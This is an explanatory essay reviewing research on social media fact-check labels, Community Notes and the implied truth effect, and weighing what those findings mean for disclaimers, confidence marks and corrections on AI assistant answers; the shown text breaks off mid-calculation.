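# What research on social media fact-check labels implies for warnings and corrections in AI assistants

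## From labels on posts to warnings on AI answers

Fact-check labels are notices that social media platforms attach to posts to tell readers that a claim is false, disputed or misleading. Facebook began using them after the 2016 US presidential election, and other platforms followed. Researchers have since published hundreds of papers on these labels and other ways to limit online misinformation. By early 2025, the Prosocial Design Network (2025), a group that promotes evidence-based platform design, had counted at least 13 reviews and meta-analyses. AI assistants, which are conversational systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that run on large language models, now carry warnings too: a line under the chat box about possible mistakes, links to sources, and sometimes a statement of doubt inside the answer. Experiments on these warnings are newer and fewer. The older research can help where such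 experiments are lacking, but only where its findings still apply when an assistant warns about text it produced itself. That is a large change from Facebook labelling what other people had written.

### From "disputed" tags to panels and screens

Facebook's first labelling scheme dates from December 2016. Users reported a story as a hoax, and Facebook combined their reports with other signals to choose stories for outside fact-checking organisations. If the checkers judged a story fake, Facebook flagged it as "disputed" and linked to an article explaining why. Mosseri (2016), in *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News*, explained that a flagged story could also appear lower in the feed, that anyone about to share it saw a second warning, and that nobody could promote it as an advertisement. Morris (2017), in *Facebook 'Disputed News' Tag Goes Live*, reported that users spotted the tag on live posts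 in March 2017. The tag was a warning label in the strict sense, a notice on one particular item. Facebook combined it with demotion from the start, which makes the label's own effect harder to measure from platform data. When a flagged story spreads less, the notice may have put readers off, or fewer readers may have seen the story.

In December 2017, after a year of using the flags, Facebook replaced them with Related Articles, a box of other reporting on the same subject. Lyons (2017), in *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles*, gave two reasons. Academic research suggested that a red flag might entrench the belief it was meant to weaken, and in Facebook's own tests, people shared a false story less when it appeared with Related Articles than when it appeared with the flag. Related Articles is an early example of an information panel, a box that gives context or links on a topic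 without judging the item next to it.

By 2020 Facebook was putting warnings on posts again. Rosen (2020) reported in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* that it labelled about 40 million posts on COVID-19 in March of that year, based on around 4,000 fact-checking articles, and about 50 million in April, based on around 7,500. The labels far outnumbered the articles because software looked for copies of a story once a human had debunked it. In the US election campaign, Facebook labelled more than 180 million posts between March and 3 November. Those labels gave context about voting and the projected winners, with links to credible sources. Abril (2020) pointed out in *Facebook reveals that massive amounts of misinformation flooded its service* that the company had no figure for the falsehoods it had missed, so nobody could tell what share of the misinformation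 it had labelled.

Twitter labelled about 300,000 election tweets in the two weeks around the vote, or about 0.2% of all tweets on the subject. According to MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020), Twitter also hid almost 500 tweets behind interstitials, warnings that users had to click past, and restricted how people could share those tweets. *Do Twitter Warning Labels Work?*, an analysis from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), distinguishes the ordinary labels, which it calls a "soft intervention", from the harsher treatment of 456 tweets whose spread Twitter blocked.

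### How Community Notes chooses a note

In January 2021 Twitter began piloting a system, then named Birdwatch, that relies on volunteers instead of professional fact-checkers. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. Deciding which notes to show the public is difficult. An early version picked a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful", a rule that an organised group could exploit. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), Twitter replaced vote counting on 28 February 2022 with a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

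Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the formula. The algorithm predicts each rating as a sum:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The left side is the predicted rating of note *n* by user *u*, where 0 means unhelpful and 1 means helpful. The term μ measures how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ measures how lenient this rater is. The product *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ measures how well the note's slant fits the rater's viewpoint. The algorithm infers both from past ratings, without information about anyone's politics. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency cannot explain, and the algorithm scores the note on this term alone.

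Suppose nine in ten raters have viewpoint +1 and the tenth has −1, all are equally lenient, and μ is 0.5. Everyone in the large camp finds note A helpful, and everyone in the small camp finds it unhelpful. On a vote count, A gets 90% and passes the 84% rule. But the formula reproduces those ratings perfectly with *f*ₙ = 0.5 and *i*ₙ = 0, so A gets no credit. Note B is rated helpful by 80% of each camp. It fails the 84% rule, but its slant is zero and its *i*ₙ is 0.3, so it scores higher than A under the formula.

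X (formerly Twitter) still works on this principle. A note keeps the status "Needs More Ratings" until raters with different viewpoints agree on whether it is helpful. If they agree that it is, everyone sees it under the post. In practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear, and most notes never appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 10.4% for human-written notes, even after excluding those with too few ratings to settle their status.

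AI systems now write much of what X displays as notes, though human raters still decide which notes appear. X accepted the first AI note writer in September 2025. The publication Indicator found that eight AI contributors accounted for 50.3% of visible notes in May 2026. In June, Community Writer, a system run by X's own team, produced 52% of displayed notes by itself.

In 2025, Meta, Facebook's parent company, replaced third-party fact-checking in the United States with a version of Community Notes. According to Meta's help page *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, the company publishes notes only in the United States, is testing the system in 16 Latin American countries without yet showing notes to the public, and is continuing fact-checking outside the United States for now. Unlike a "false" rating from a fact-checker, a note does not reduce a post's reach.

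Meta's Community Notes cover far less content than its fact-check labels. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compared the roughly 50,000 notes from Meta's first year and a half with more than 49 million items that received fact-check labels in the European Union during 2025. Comparing notes with labelled items exaggerates the difference, because one fact-check can label thousands of items. Mündges attributes the gap to how labels and notes spread. Fact-check labels are applied automatically to copies of a claim, while Meta adds a note to a near-identical post only if contributors agree to it. In a narrower test, Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on just 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's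 content decisions, has urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because notes often rely on it.

### What AI assistants show

The most common warning on an AI assistant is the standing disclaimer, a fixed notice that accompanies every answer regardless of its content. TechMagic's *AI patterns library*, a software company's catalogue of interface designs, shows Microsoft Copilot's disclaimer under the text box, which it calls the usual spot, and Claude's directly under the message, beside the buttons for copying it. The travel site Booking puts its disclaimer at the top of the conversation, where it scrolls out of view after a reply or two.

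Terms of use contain stronger warnings. In its October 2025 terms for Copilot, Microsoft described the product as "for entertainment purposes only" and, as TechSpot reported, told people to use it at their own risk. Microsoft has since promised to revise what it called "legacy language"; TechBriefly (2026) noted similar cautions from OpenAI and xAI.

In *How can we combat online misinformation?*, Johansson, Enock and colleagues (2022) distinguish fact-check labels, which concern particular content, from general warnings, which remind people that misinformation exists and encourage them to scrutinise what they see. A standing disclaimer under a chatbot's answers works as a general warning, even though it sits next to each answer as a label would. It is identical under correct and invented answers, so it cannot help people tell them apart.

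Other devices vary with the answer. An assistant that searches the web can attach source links to its statements. A passage mark shows that part of an answer is more or less certain. In 2023, for example, Google gave its Bard chatbot a button that coloured sentences according to whether a web search found similar or conflicting material. A confidence indicator rates the whole answer with a percentage, a label or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure". Developers can also train a model to write cautions into its replies, and these appear and disappear between versions. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study that tested models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers on 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images and found fewer disclaimers than before. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor, on its own, as a disclaimer. Finally,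 an assistant may correct the user, for instance when a question rests on a false premise, which is roughly what a fact-checker does to a post.

### Author, checker, carrier, reader

Each of these arrangements involves four roles: writing the claim, checking it, delivering it to an audience, and reading it.

| Arrangement | Author | Checker | Carrier | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's "disputed" flag | A website or user | An outside fact-checking organisation | Facebook | Anyone with the story in their feed |
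| Community Notes | A user | Volunteer raters, with human and AI note writers | X or Meta | Anyone who sees the post |
| Standing disclaimer | The assistant | Nobody | The assistant | The person who asked |
| Passage mark or confidence indicator | The assistant | The same assistant, or a tool attached to it | The assistant | The person who asked |
| Source links | The assistant | The reader, if they follow the links | The assistant | The person who asked |
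| Correction of a user | The user | The assistant | The assistant | The same user |

Facebook deliberately separated hosting posts from judging whether they were true. Mosseri wrote in 2016 that the company could not become an arbiter of truth, and Meta repeated the point on its Community Notes page a decade later. The developer of an assistant cannot take the same position, because its own product generated the disputed sentence.

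Because an AI assistant both writes and checks its answers, it can also correct an error in its draft. A social media platform can label, demote or delete a post it doubts, but it cannot reasonably rewrite what a user said. Warnings on AI answers should then remain only where checking leaves a doubt unresolved, and readers may fairly wonder why a product would show a statement together with a warning against it.

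A check is less trustworthy when the checker shares the assistant's flaws. Suppose an assistant gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and an independent checker catches 80% of errors of every kind. Two wrong answers get through. Now suppose that six of the ten errors come from a flaw in the training data that the checker shares, so it catches none of those six. Nearly seven wrong answers get through, and all of them appear to have been checked. Community Notes looks for agreement between people who usually disagree for much the same reason: their mistakes are less likely to coincide. X's Community Writer is only partly independent. Grok models draft the notes, and a customised Grok model, closely related to those that wrote them, rejects drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. People with differing views then rate the remaining drafts, a step that ordinary chatbot answers don't go through before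 they reach the reader.

Readers also ask for an AI answer, whereas a post appears in their feed without their asking, and they lose nothing by ignoring it. Rosen reported that 95% of the time, people who saw Facebook's COVID-19 warnings did not go on to view the original content. Someone who asks an assistant a question wants the answer, and if they skip it, they still don't have one. They also have no other posts to scroll to. On a feed, a label on one item can change how people judge the unlabelled items around it. In a conversation, the surrounding items are other sentences in the same answer and other answers from the same source.

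An AI assistant can at least warn readers sooner than a Community Note can, because its warning can appear with the claim. A Community Note usually takes hours to appear, and by then about 80% of a post's retweets have happened on average, according to the Prosocial Design Network.

### How to tell whether a warning works

Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy (2025), in *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions*, sorted the existing ways of evaluating warnings into measures of behaviour, trust and credibility, usability, and psychological effects, and found no standard set. Sharing is easy to count, but people share things for reasons other than belief. Accuracy ratings come closer to measuring belief, but they rely on self-reports. The wording of the question also matters. Wojcik and colleagues asked people whether a tweet was accurate and whether they agreed with its claim. They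 found substantial effects on agreement that did not appear in the accuracy ratings.

A study that includes only false items will mislead, whatever question participants answer. Suppose people believe 60% of true items and 30% of false ones. Their discernment is the difference, 30 percentage points. Warning A lowers belief to 50% of true items and 20% of false ones. Belief in false items falls by a third, but discernment stays at 30 points because people have become more suspicious of everything. Warning B also lowers belief in false items to 20% but leaves belief in true items at 60%, so discernment rises to 40 points.

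Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how observers pick out faint signals from noise, gives this distinction a more exact form. It supposes that each item produces some inner impression of plausibility, that true items produce stronger impressions on average, and that a person answers "true" whenever the impression passes a threshold. Two quantities then describe the person. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average impressions of true and false items, in standard deviations. Response bias, written *c*, locates the threshold: at zero it lies midway between the two averages, and higher values mean a greater readiness to reject. If *H* is the share of true items believed, *F* the share of false items believed, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then

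$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

| | True items believed | False items believed | Discernment | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Warning A | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Warning B | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 1.09 | 0.29 |

Warning A mostly moves the threshold, and warning B mostly improves sensitivity. The simple gap shows no improvement from warning A, while *d*′ shows a small one, because the normal curve used to calculate *d*′ stretches differences between rates close to 0% or 100%. A small disagreement between two studies may therefore result from their use of different measures.

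Whether extra suspicion does harm depends on how much of what people see is false. If half of 100 items are false, a warning might stop people believing five of the false ones and five of the true ones. The same warning, applied to 100 answers from an assistant that is right 90% of the time, would stop them believing one false answer and nine true ones. Researchers studying assistants often measure what people do with advice as well as what they believe. Overreliance is following the assistant when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. As assistants become more accurate, a warning that only increases distrust will cause more underreliance for each case of overreliance it prevents.

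## What a warning does to the post that carries it

A fact-checker's label on a false headline lowers belief in that headline by about a quarter, at least in survey experiments. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 of their own experiments with 14,133 people in the United States. Participants saw a mix of true and false news posts and were randomly assigned to see either warnings similar to Facebook's on most of the false ones or no warnings at all. Ten of the experiments measured how accurate participants thought each headline was, and eleven measured how willing they were to share it. Each person judged between 12 and 36 headlines, and 16 of the 21 experiments used the same short format across eight recruitment services, so the result does not depend on a single pool of survey takers (MIT Initiative on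 the Digital Economy, *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work*, 2024).

The labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Both reductions are relative to the level without labels, so if 40 people in 100 would believe a headline without a label, about 29 would believe it with one.

Martel and Rand mainly wanted to know whether labels fail with the people who need them most, since American conservatives are more likely than others to see and share misinformation and less likely to trust fact-checkers. The researchers measured trust with eight questions they had validated in a survey of 1,000 people. Among the most distrustful participants, labels still reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. In a master's thesis based on an earlier analysis of the experiments, Martel (2023) found that distrust weakened the effect on belief but found no evidence that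 it weakened the effect on sharing.

The MIT brief lists several possible reasons why people heed fact-checkers they say they distrust. Sharing a story already marked as false could damage a person's reputation. Some Republicans may profess more distrust than they feel. Others may trust fact-checkers' skill but not their choice of stories. A label may also prompt people to look harder at the headline and notice other signs that it is false. In a private chat with an AI assistant, nobody's reputation is at stake, but a warning could still prompt the user to look again.

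The experiments tested labels under favourable conditions. A high share of the false posts had labels, so participants saw labels often, and the labelled posts really were false. Labels are much rarer on a real platform. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of research, cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never got a publicly visible note. The 27.6% figure therefore applies only to posts that have a label. How much a labelling programme reduces belief in misinformation overall also depends on how many false posts it labels and how readers judge the posts without labels.

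### Wording, timing and the name on the label

An earlier review, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023), concluded that the size of a label's effect depends on how a platform implements it and on the content it is attached to. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues) tested one such choice, the wording, in May 2017 by comparing Facebook's original "Disputed" tag with a blunter "Rated false" tag. The researchers recruited 2,994 Americans online and showed most of them nine political headlines, six of them false. In the groups that saw tags, four of the six false headlines carried one of the two, attributed to Snopes.com and PolitiFact. Without a tag, 29% of participants rated a false headline somewhat or very accurate, compared with 19% with the "Disputed" tag and 16% with the "Rated false" tag.

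The blunter wording worked better, and the difference was statistically clear on the four-point accuracy scale participants used. But most of the reduction came from having any tag. "Disputed" accounted for ten points, and an explicit verdict for three more. Other differences between experiments can matter more than wording. Clayton and colleagues noted that an earlier study by Pennycook and Rand found a drop of only 3.7 points from a "Disputed" tag. Neither tag in their own experiment had a measurable effect on how likely people said they were to share a headline.

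Automated labels are often hedged, so they are closer to what an assistant might say about its own answer. Lim and Perrault (2024), in *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels*, told 200 Americans that a computer program was checking posts, then showed them false posts with and without the words "This post may be false". The label reduced the proportion of posts that people wanted to comment on from 25% to 20%. The proportion they wanted to share fell from 3.8% to 2.5%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the proportion they wanted to like did not fall. Because so few people were willing to share anything, a study of this size could easily miss a real effect on sharing. The study also had no group that saw a definite label, so it cannot show how much the hedging weakened the label.

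Lim and Perrault then added reasons to the warning. When the label said that the post was spreading widely and very quickly, people wanted to share 7.5% of the posts, more than with any other label. Perhaps they read the warning as a sign that the post was popular. Explanations that address the claim itself look more promising. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants rated their trust in different kinds of fact-check from 0 to 1. A plain flag scored 0.59 when it came from experts and 0.57 when it came from other users, while a note explaining what was misleading scored 0.63. The explanation made more difference than the choice between experts and users, though these ratings measure trust in the fact-check, not belief in the post.

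Zhang tested two of Twitter's label designs on misinformation about immigration and found that neither directly reduced its credibility or people's intention to share it.

The effect of a warning's timing is less clear. Martel and Rand noted in their review that researchers had studied corrections delivered after exposure much more than labels that appear with the claim. In most of the label experiments, the question about belief follows within seconds. Clayton and colleagues warned, citing earlier work, that "disputed" tags may not, over time, counteract the effects of having seen a false headline. An assistant could warn before it answers, mark a sentence as it appears, or retract the sentence later. The label experiments bear directly only on marks that appear with the text, and mainly on what readers think at that moment.

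In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) tested whether a warning's effect depends on who issues it. Each of 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter saw eight posts, four of them false. Depending on the group, the false posts carried no warning or a warning attributed to the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. Horne scored trust from −1 (complete distrust) to +1 (complete trust). Every kind of warning lowered trust in the false posts: AI by 0.16, fact-checkers by 0.13, other users by 0.12 and the platform by 0.11. After Horne adjusted for the number of comparisons, the differences between sources were small enough that they could be due to chance. Earlier work on sharing had found warnings from fact-checkers the most effective and warnings from AI the least.

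The source of the warning mattered more to people who distrusted news organisations. For them, the AI warning had more than twice the effect of warnings from fact-checkers or other users, and the platform's warning had no significant effect. This is encouraging for automated checking, but the AI tool in Horne's May 2023 study judged other people's posts. Horne did not test an AI system's warnings about its own text.

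### Labels on Twitter, notes on X

The first studies of real labels seemed to contradict the experiments. Zannettou (2021), in *I Won the Election!*, collected 2,244 labelled tweets by 853 users, most of them from the weeks around the 2020 US election, and found that they got more engagement than unlabelled tweets. The label on 58% of them read "This claim about election fraud is disputed". *Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation* found the same pattern in a single account. According to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Despite warning labels, Trump's election misinformation tweets spread widely* (2021), 303 of 1,149 political tweets by Trump carried a label, and these spread further and for longer than the tweets Twitter left alone.

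Neither comparison shows that labels helped the tweets spread. Zannettou thought Twitter had probably chosen tweets to label because they were already popular. The count also included engagement from before the warning, because Zannettou could not see when each label was added. The researchers who studied Trump's tweets also said they could not separate the label's effect from that of Twitter's choice of which tweets to label. But Twitter reported a 29% decrease in quote tweets of labelled posts, according to *Misinformation Warning Labels* (2021).

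Community Notes allow a better test, because X publishes its data on notes, including those never shown to the public. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023. Volunteers had proposed a note for each post, but only 6,757 notes won enough agreement to appear. The study compared each post that had a visible note with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without visible notes whose views, likes, replies and reposts had followed the same course until the note appeared. The difference between the two afterwards is an estimate of the note's effect. On average, after the note appeared, posts received 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes, 21.9% fewer replies and 13.5% fewer views than their controls.

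Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, used a different method and a larger sample of 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They matched posts with a visible note to similar posts without one, and compared how reposting changed in each group. Notes cut later reposts by 62.0%. For the months that both studies cover, the estimates are closer, at about 46% from Slaughter's group and between 46% and 55% from Chuai's. Notes had less effect on posts by verified users and accounts with many followers, and on posts about politics, health or the economy.

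Notes also lead people to delete their posts. X displays a note once its helpfulness score reaches 0.4, so Chuai's group compared posts whose notes scored just below that threshold with posts whose notes scored just above it. The odds of deletion were 103.4% higher above the threshold. About 9.8% of posts without a visible note were deleted, so this increase in odds implies a deletion rate of about 18% for posts with one.

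However, the notes do little to stop corrected users from posting misleading material again. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) tracked 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction and found no overall change in how much they posted or how much of it was misleading. The quarter of accounts that had been posting the most misleading material posted 10.2% more afterwards.

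These figures describe what happens after a note appears. Over a post's whole life the reductions are much smaller: 11.6% of reposts in Slaughter and colleagues' study and 15.3% in the 2024 study by Chuai's group. The gap is largely a matter of arithmetic:

$$\text{overall reduction} = \text{share of reposts still to come} \times \text{reduction after the note}$$

Slaughter and colleagues estimated that an average post would have collected 2,234 reposts without a note. It collected 1,975, so the note prevented 259, or about 11.6% of the 2,234. If those 259 were 46.1% of the reposts that would otherwise have followed the note, then about 562 reposts, or 25% of the 2,234, were still to come when the note appeared, and the other 75% had happened before anyone saw it.

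Speed therefore matters a great deal, as Slaughter and colleagues found when they sorted the posts by how long the note took:

| Time from post to note | Reduction in reposts after the note | Reduction over the post's life |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that got their note after more than 47 hours gained views and replies, possibly because the notes drew attention to posts people had stopped reading. This is only an association between timing and engagement, since posts that got notes quickly may differ from the others in other ways.

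Most notes appear after a post's spread has peaked. In the 2024 study, half of the notes had appeared by 18.1 hours after the post, but a typical post had collected half of its reposts in about six hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median wait of 15.3 hours for a first helpful note and a mean of 65.7. Chuai's group calculated that if every note had appeared two hours after its post, notes would have prevented 53.1% of all reposts instead of 15.3%. Volunteers also seem to be struggling to keep up. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), the number of submitted notes rose by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Notes need ratings to appear, so this could lengthen the wait.

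Delay may also explain some of the conflicting results. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) calls it curious that Chuai's group reported a large reduction in one paper and no effect on engagement with misinformation in another. A late note can strongly affect the people who see it and still make little difference to a post's total engagement.

### Why surveys and feeds give different numbers

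Attention is one reason. A survey asks people about a headline, so they have to read it and have a good chance of noticing the label. Even then they miss a good deal. About 90% of the people who saw warnings in Horne's experiment remembered seeing some, but on average they correctly recalled only 60% of the headlines that had carried one. Someone scrolling through a feed, with no question to answer, probably notices less.

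Selection can distort field results in either direction. Platforms tend to label posts that are already spreading, which is why the tweets labelled in 2020 looked so successful. Studies of Community Notes reduce this problem by comparing posts with similar histories, but they cannot remove it, because a post whose note failed to win agreement may have been less clearly false. Slaughter and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated their analysis using only comparison posts whose notes had scored well.

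Late labels shrink the totals, as the arithmetic above shows. Surveys have no equivalent, because the label is there from the start.

One difference works in the opposite direction. When a person decides not to repost something, their followers do not see it from them and cannot pass it on. If a note makes each reader 30% less likely to repost, the first round of reposts falls to 70% of what it would have been, the second to 49% and the third to 34%. The effect on total reposts can therefore be much larger than the effect on any one reader. Two findings fit this account. In the 2024 study, the reduction grew from 38.6% in the first hour after a note to 68.2% in the twelfth, and Slaughter and colleagues found that notes shortened chains of reposting by more than the overall drop in reposts would predict. The chains may also have shortened because people further from the author feel less loyalty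 to them.

Surveys and field tests agree fairly well on how much warnings affect individual decisions. Slaughter and colleagues report a randomised test in which X compared users who could see notes with users who could not. Notes reduced liking and reposting by 25% to 34%. In surveys, Martel and Rand found that warnings reduced willingness to share by 24.7%.

The individual figure is the better guide for an AI assistant. Its answer usually has one reader, so there is no chain of reposts to interrupt and no reason to expect reductions of 46% or 62%. But a warning that arrives with the answer reaches everyone who reads it. Reposts are public, and Slaughter and colleagues caution that people may stop endorsing a post in public without changing their minds about it. Someone reading a chatbot's answer alone has no audience to worry about, so the figures for belief are more relevant than those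 for sharing.

### What an assistant's warning about its own answer lacks

The warnings that most clearly worked in these studies were about one particular post, gave a verdict on it, and came from someone other than its author. An assistant's warning about its own answer can be specific to that answer, but it usually gives no definite verdict and almost never involves a separate checker.

A standing disclaimer is the same on every answer, so it doesn't single out any item. Marks on specific passages do, and so do confidence indicators, though less precisely. A headline generally makes one claim, but an answer may make a dozen, and a reader who sees "80% confident" under such an answer can't tell which claims to check.

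An assistant's warnings will usually lack a definite verdict, because it can correct the errors it finds and its remaining warnings mostly express doubt. Lim and Perrault's weak results for "This post may be false" are probably a better guide to such warnings than Clayton and colleagues' results, which suggest that vaguer wording weakens a warning only slightly. Clayton and colleagues found that "Disputed" had most of the effect of "Rated false", but their "Disputed" tag named two fact-checking organisations that had examined the story and challenged it. "This may be inaccurate" conveys much less. The exception is a retraction, which gives a definite verdict that the assistant's earlier statement was wrong, after the reader has taken in the claim.

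Assistants also cast doubt on statements that turn out to be right. In the experiments by Horne and by Martel and Rand, every labelled post was false, so a reader who believed it less was better informed. Suppose instead that an assistant marks 100 sentences as doubtful, 70 of which are correct, and that a reader would otherwise have believed them all. If the marks reduced belief by 27.6% for true and false sentences alike, the reader would stop believing about 8 false sentences and 19 true ones. Such marks help only if the reader checks the doubtful sentences instead of just trusting them less.

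The effect of having no separate checker is harder to measure. Horne found that trust in false posts fell by similar amounts whoever issued the warning, but all four warners were judging somebody else's claim, so the result may not apply to an assistant warning about its own answer. The platform comes closest to an assistant, because it had delivered the post, and its warnings had no significant effect on people who distrusted news organisations or social media. Readers might give extra weight to an assistant's warning about its own answer, since the warning makes the product look less reliable. Or they might take it for a legal formality and keep believing the answer. The label experiments cannot show which reaction is more common, because every warning in them came from somebody other than the post's author.

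## What a warning does to posts left without one

Labels on some false posts can make people trust the remaining posts more. A reader who sees "false" under several headlines may assume that fact-checkers also looked at the others and found nothing wrong. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) gave this rise in belief its name. Making up a false story takes much less work than debunking one, so most false posts never get a label. The paper raised the concern that a small increase in belief in each of those posts could outweigh a large drop in belief in the few labelled ones.

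### Why a missing label counts as evidence

Pennycook and colleagues found that even a perfectly rational reader would show this effect. They modeled a reader who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In the model, the reader gives a post a probability *p* of being true before noticing whether it has a label. The reader also thinks there is a chance *c* that fact-checkers have checked the post, and a chance *e*, below one half, that a check gives the wrong verdict. The platform labels only the posts that checkers judge false.

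A true post goes without a label unless checkers examined it and made a mistake, so its chance of having no label is 1 − *ce*. A false post goes without one unless checkers examined it and got it right, so its chance is 1 − *c*(1 − *e*). The first number is larger whenever *e* is below one half, which makes a missing label a small piece of evidence that the post is true. Bayes' rule then gives the reader's belief in an unlabelled post:

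$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{no label}) = \frac{p(1-ce)}{p(1-ce) + (1-p)\,(1-c(1-e))}$$

Suppose a reader starts at *p* = 0.6 and thinks checkers make mistakes 10% of the time. If the reader thinks checkers look at half of all posts, their belief that an unlabelled post is true rises to 0.57 / 0.79, or 0.72. If the reader thinks checkers look at 5%, that belief rises only to 0.61.

| Share of posts the reader thinks are checked | Belief in a labelled post | Belief in an unlabelled post |
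|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| 75% | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.14 | 0.93 |

Belief in a labelled post is the same in every row because the label shows that somebody checked the post, so only the checkers' accuracy matters. Belief in an unlabelled post depends heavily on how much checking the reader thinks is happening.

The model also points to a remedy. If checkers put "true" labels on the posts they find accurate, then every post they have checked has a label, and an unlabelled post is one that nobody has looked at. True and false posts are equally likely to be in that position, with probability 1 − *c*, so the missing label carries no information:

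$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-c)} = p$$

Belief goes back to 0.6, assuming that checkers choose posts without regard to whether the posts are true. If readers think checkers check suspicious posts first, an unlabelled post keeps a small advantage even when "true" labels exist.

### Two experiments with headlines

In the summer of 2017, Pennycook and colleagues showed 24 headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. One group saw no labels, and the other saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", modelled on Facebook's, on six of the 12 false headlines. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered ratings of tagged headlines by 0.032 and raised ratings of untagged ones by 0.011 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.018). Both effects are small, and the researchers thought that many participants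 might have missed or misunderstood the tag.

Belief in true and false headlines without a tag rose by about the same amount. In signal detection terms, the spillover lowered participants' threshold for belief. They became slightly more willing to believe any headline without a tag, but no better or worse at telling which of those headlines were true. The added belief is a benefit when the news is true. Across all 24 headlines, the gap between the average ratings of true and false ones was 0.310 without tags and 0.334 with them, so the tags did more good than harm in this experiment.

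Participants also had good reason to trust untagged headlines more. Half of all the headlines were true. Once six false ones had tags, 12 of the remaining 18 (67%) were true. Trusting all 18 more was justified on average, but it also meant placing more trust in the six that were false. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

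The second study, in February 2019, measured willingness to share. Its 1,568 participants all had social media accounts and were open to sharing political content. The researchers replaced the small, vague "Disputed" label with the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, and put it on 12 of the 16 false headlines. They told participants that Snopes.com had fact-checked 75% of the headlines and that those without a stamp were either unchecked or true. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true headlines.

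| | False headlines people would share | True headlines people would share |
|---|---|---|
| No stamps | 29.8% | 40.9% |
| "FALSE" stamps only: stamped | 16.1% | – |
| "FALSE" stamps only: unstamped | 36.2% | 44.5% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps: stamped | 13.7% | 46.0% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps: unstamped | 26.9% | 35.2% |

When only false headlines had stamps, people were 6.4 percentage points more willing to share a false headline without one. This time, willingness to share rose somewhat more for unstamped false headlines than for true ones. The researchers found no clear difference between the effect of having no stamp in this group and the effect of a "TRUE" stamp in the third group.

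The "TRUE" stamps removed the spillover, as the model predicts. They also reduced the share of participants who thought that somebody had checked and verified the unstamped headlines, from 38.3% with "FALSE" stamps alone to 16.0% with both kinds. This is the best evidence that the effect comes from people inferring that unstamped headlines have been checked. If it came from a general change of mood caused by seeing warnings, it should have persisted when "TRUE" stamps were added.

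But participants who saw stamps shared unstamped headlines less than the group without stamps did, which the model does not predict. Perhaps they took a missing "TRUE" stamp as a bad sign, or preferred to share headlines that had one. Sharing of true headlines without a stamp fell by almost six points. On a real platform, nearly all true posts would lack a stamp, so a "true" label would have its own drawback. Community Notes has no such label.

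### How many false posts a platform would have to label

These figures allow a rough estimate of when labels reduce the sharing of false posts overall. In the second study, a false headline lost 13.7 points of sharing if it had a stamp (29.8 minus 16.1) and gained 6.4 points if it did not (36.2 minus 29.8). If *s* is the share of false posts that get a label, the losses outweigh the gains when

$$13.7\,s > 6.4\,(1-s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s > \frac{6.4}{20.1} \approx 0.32$$

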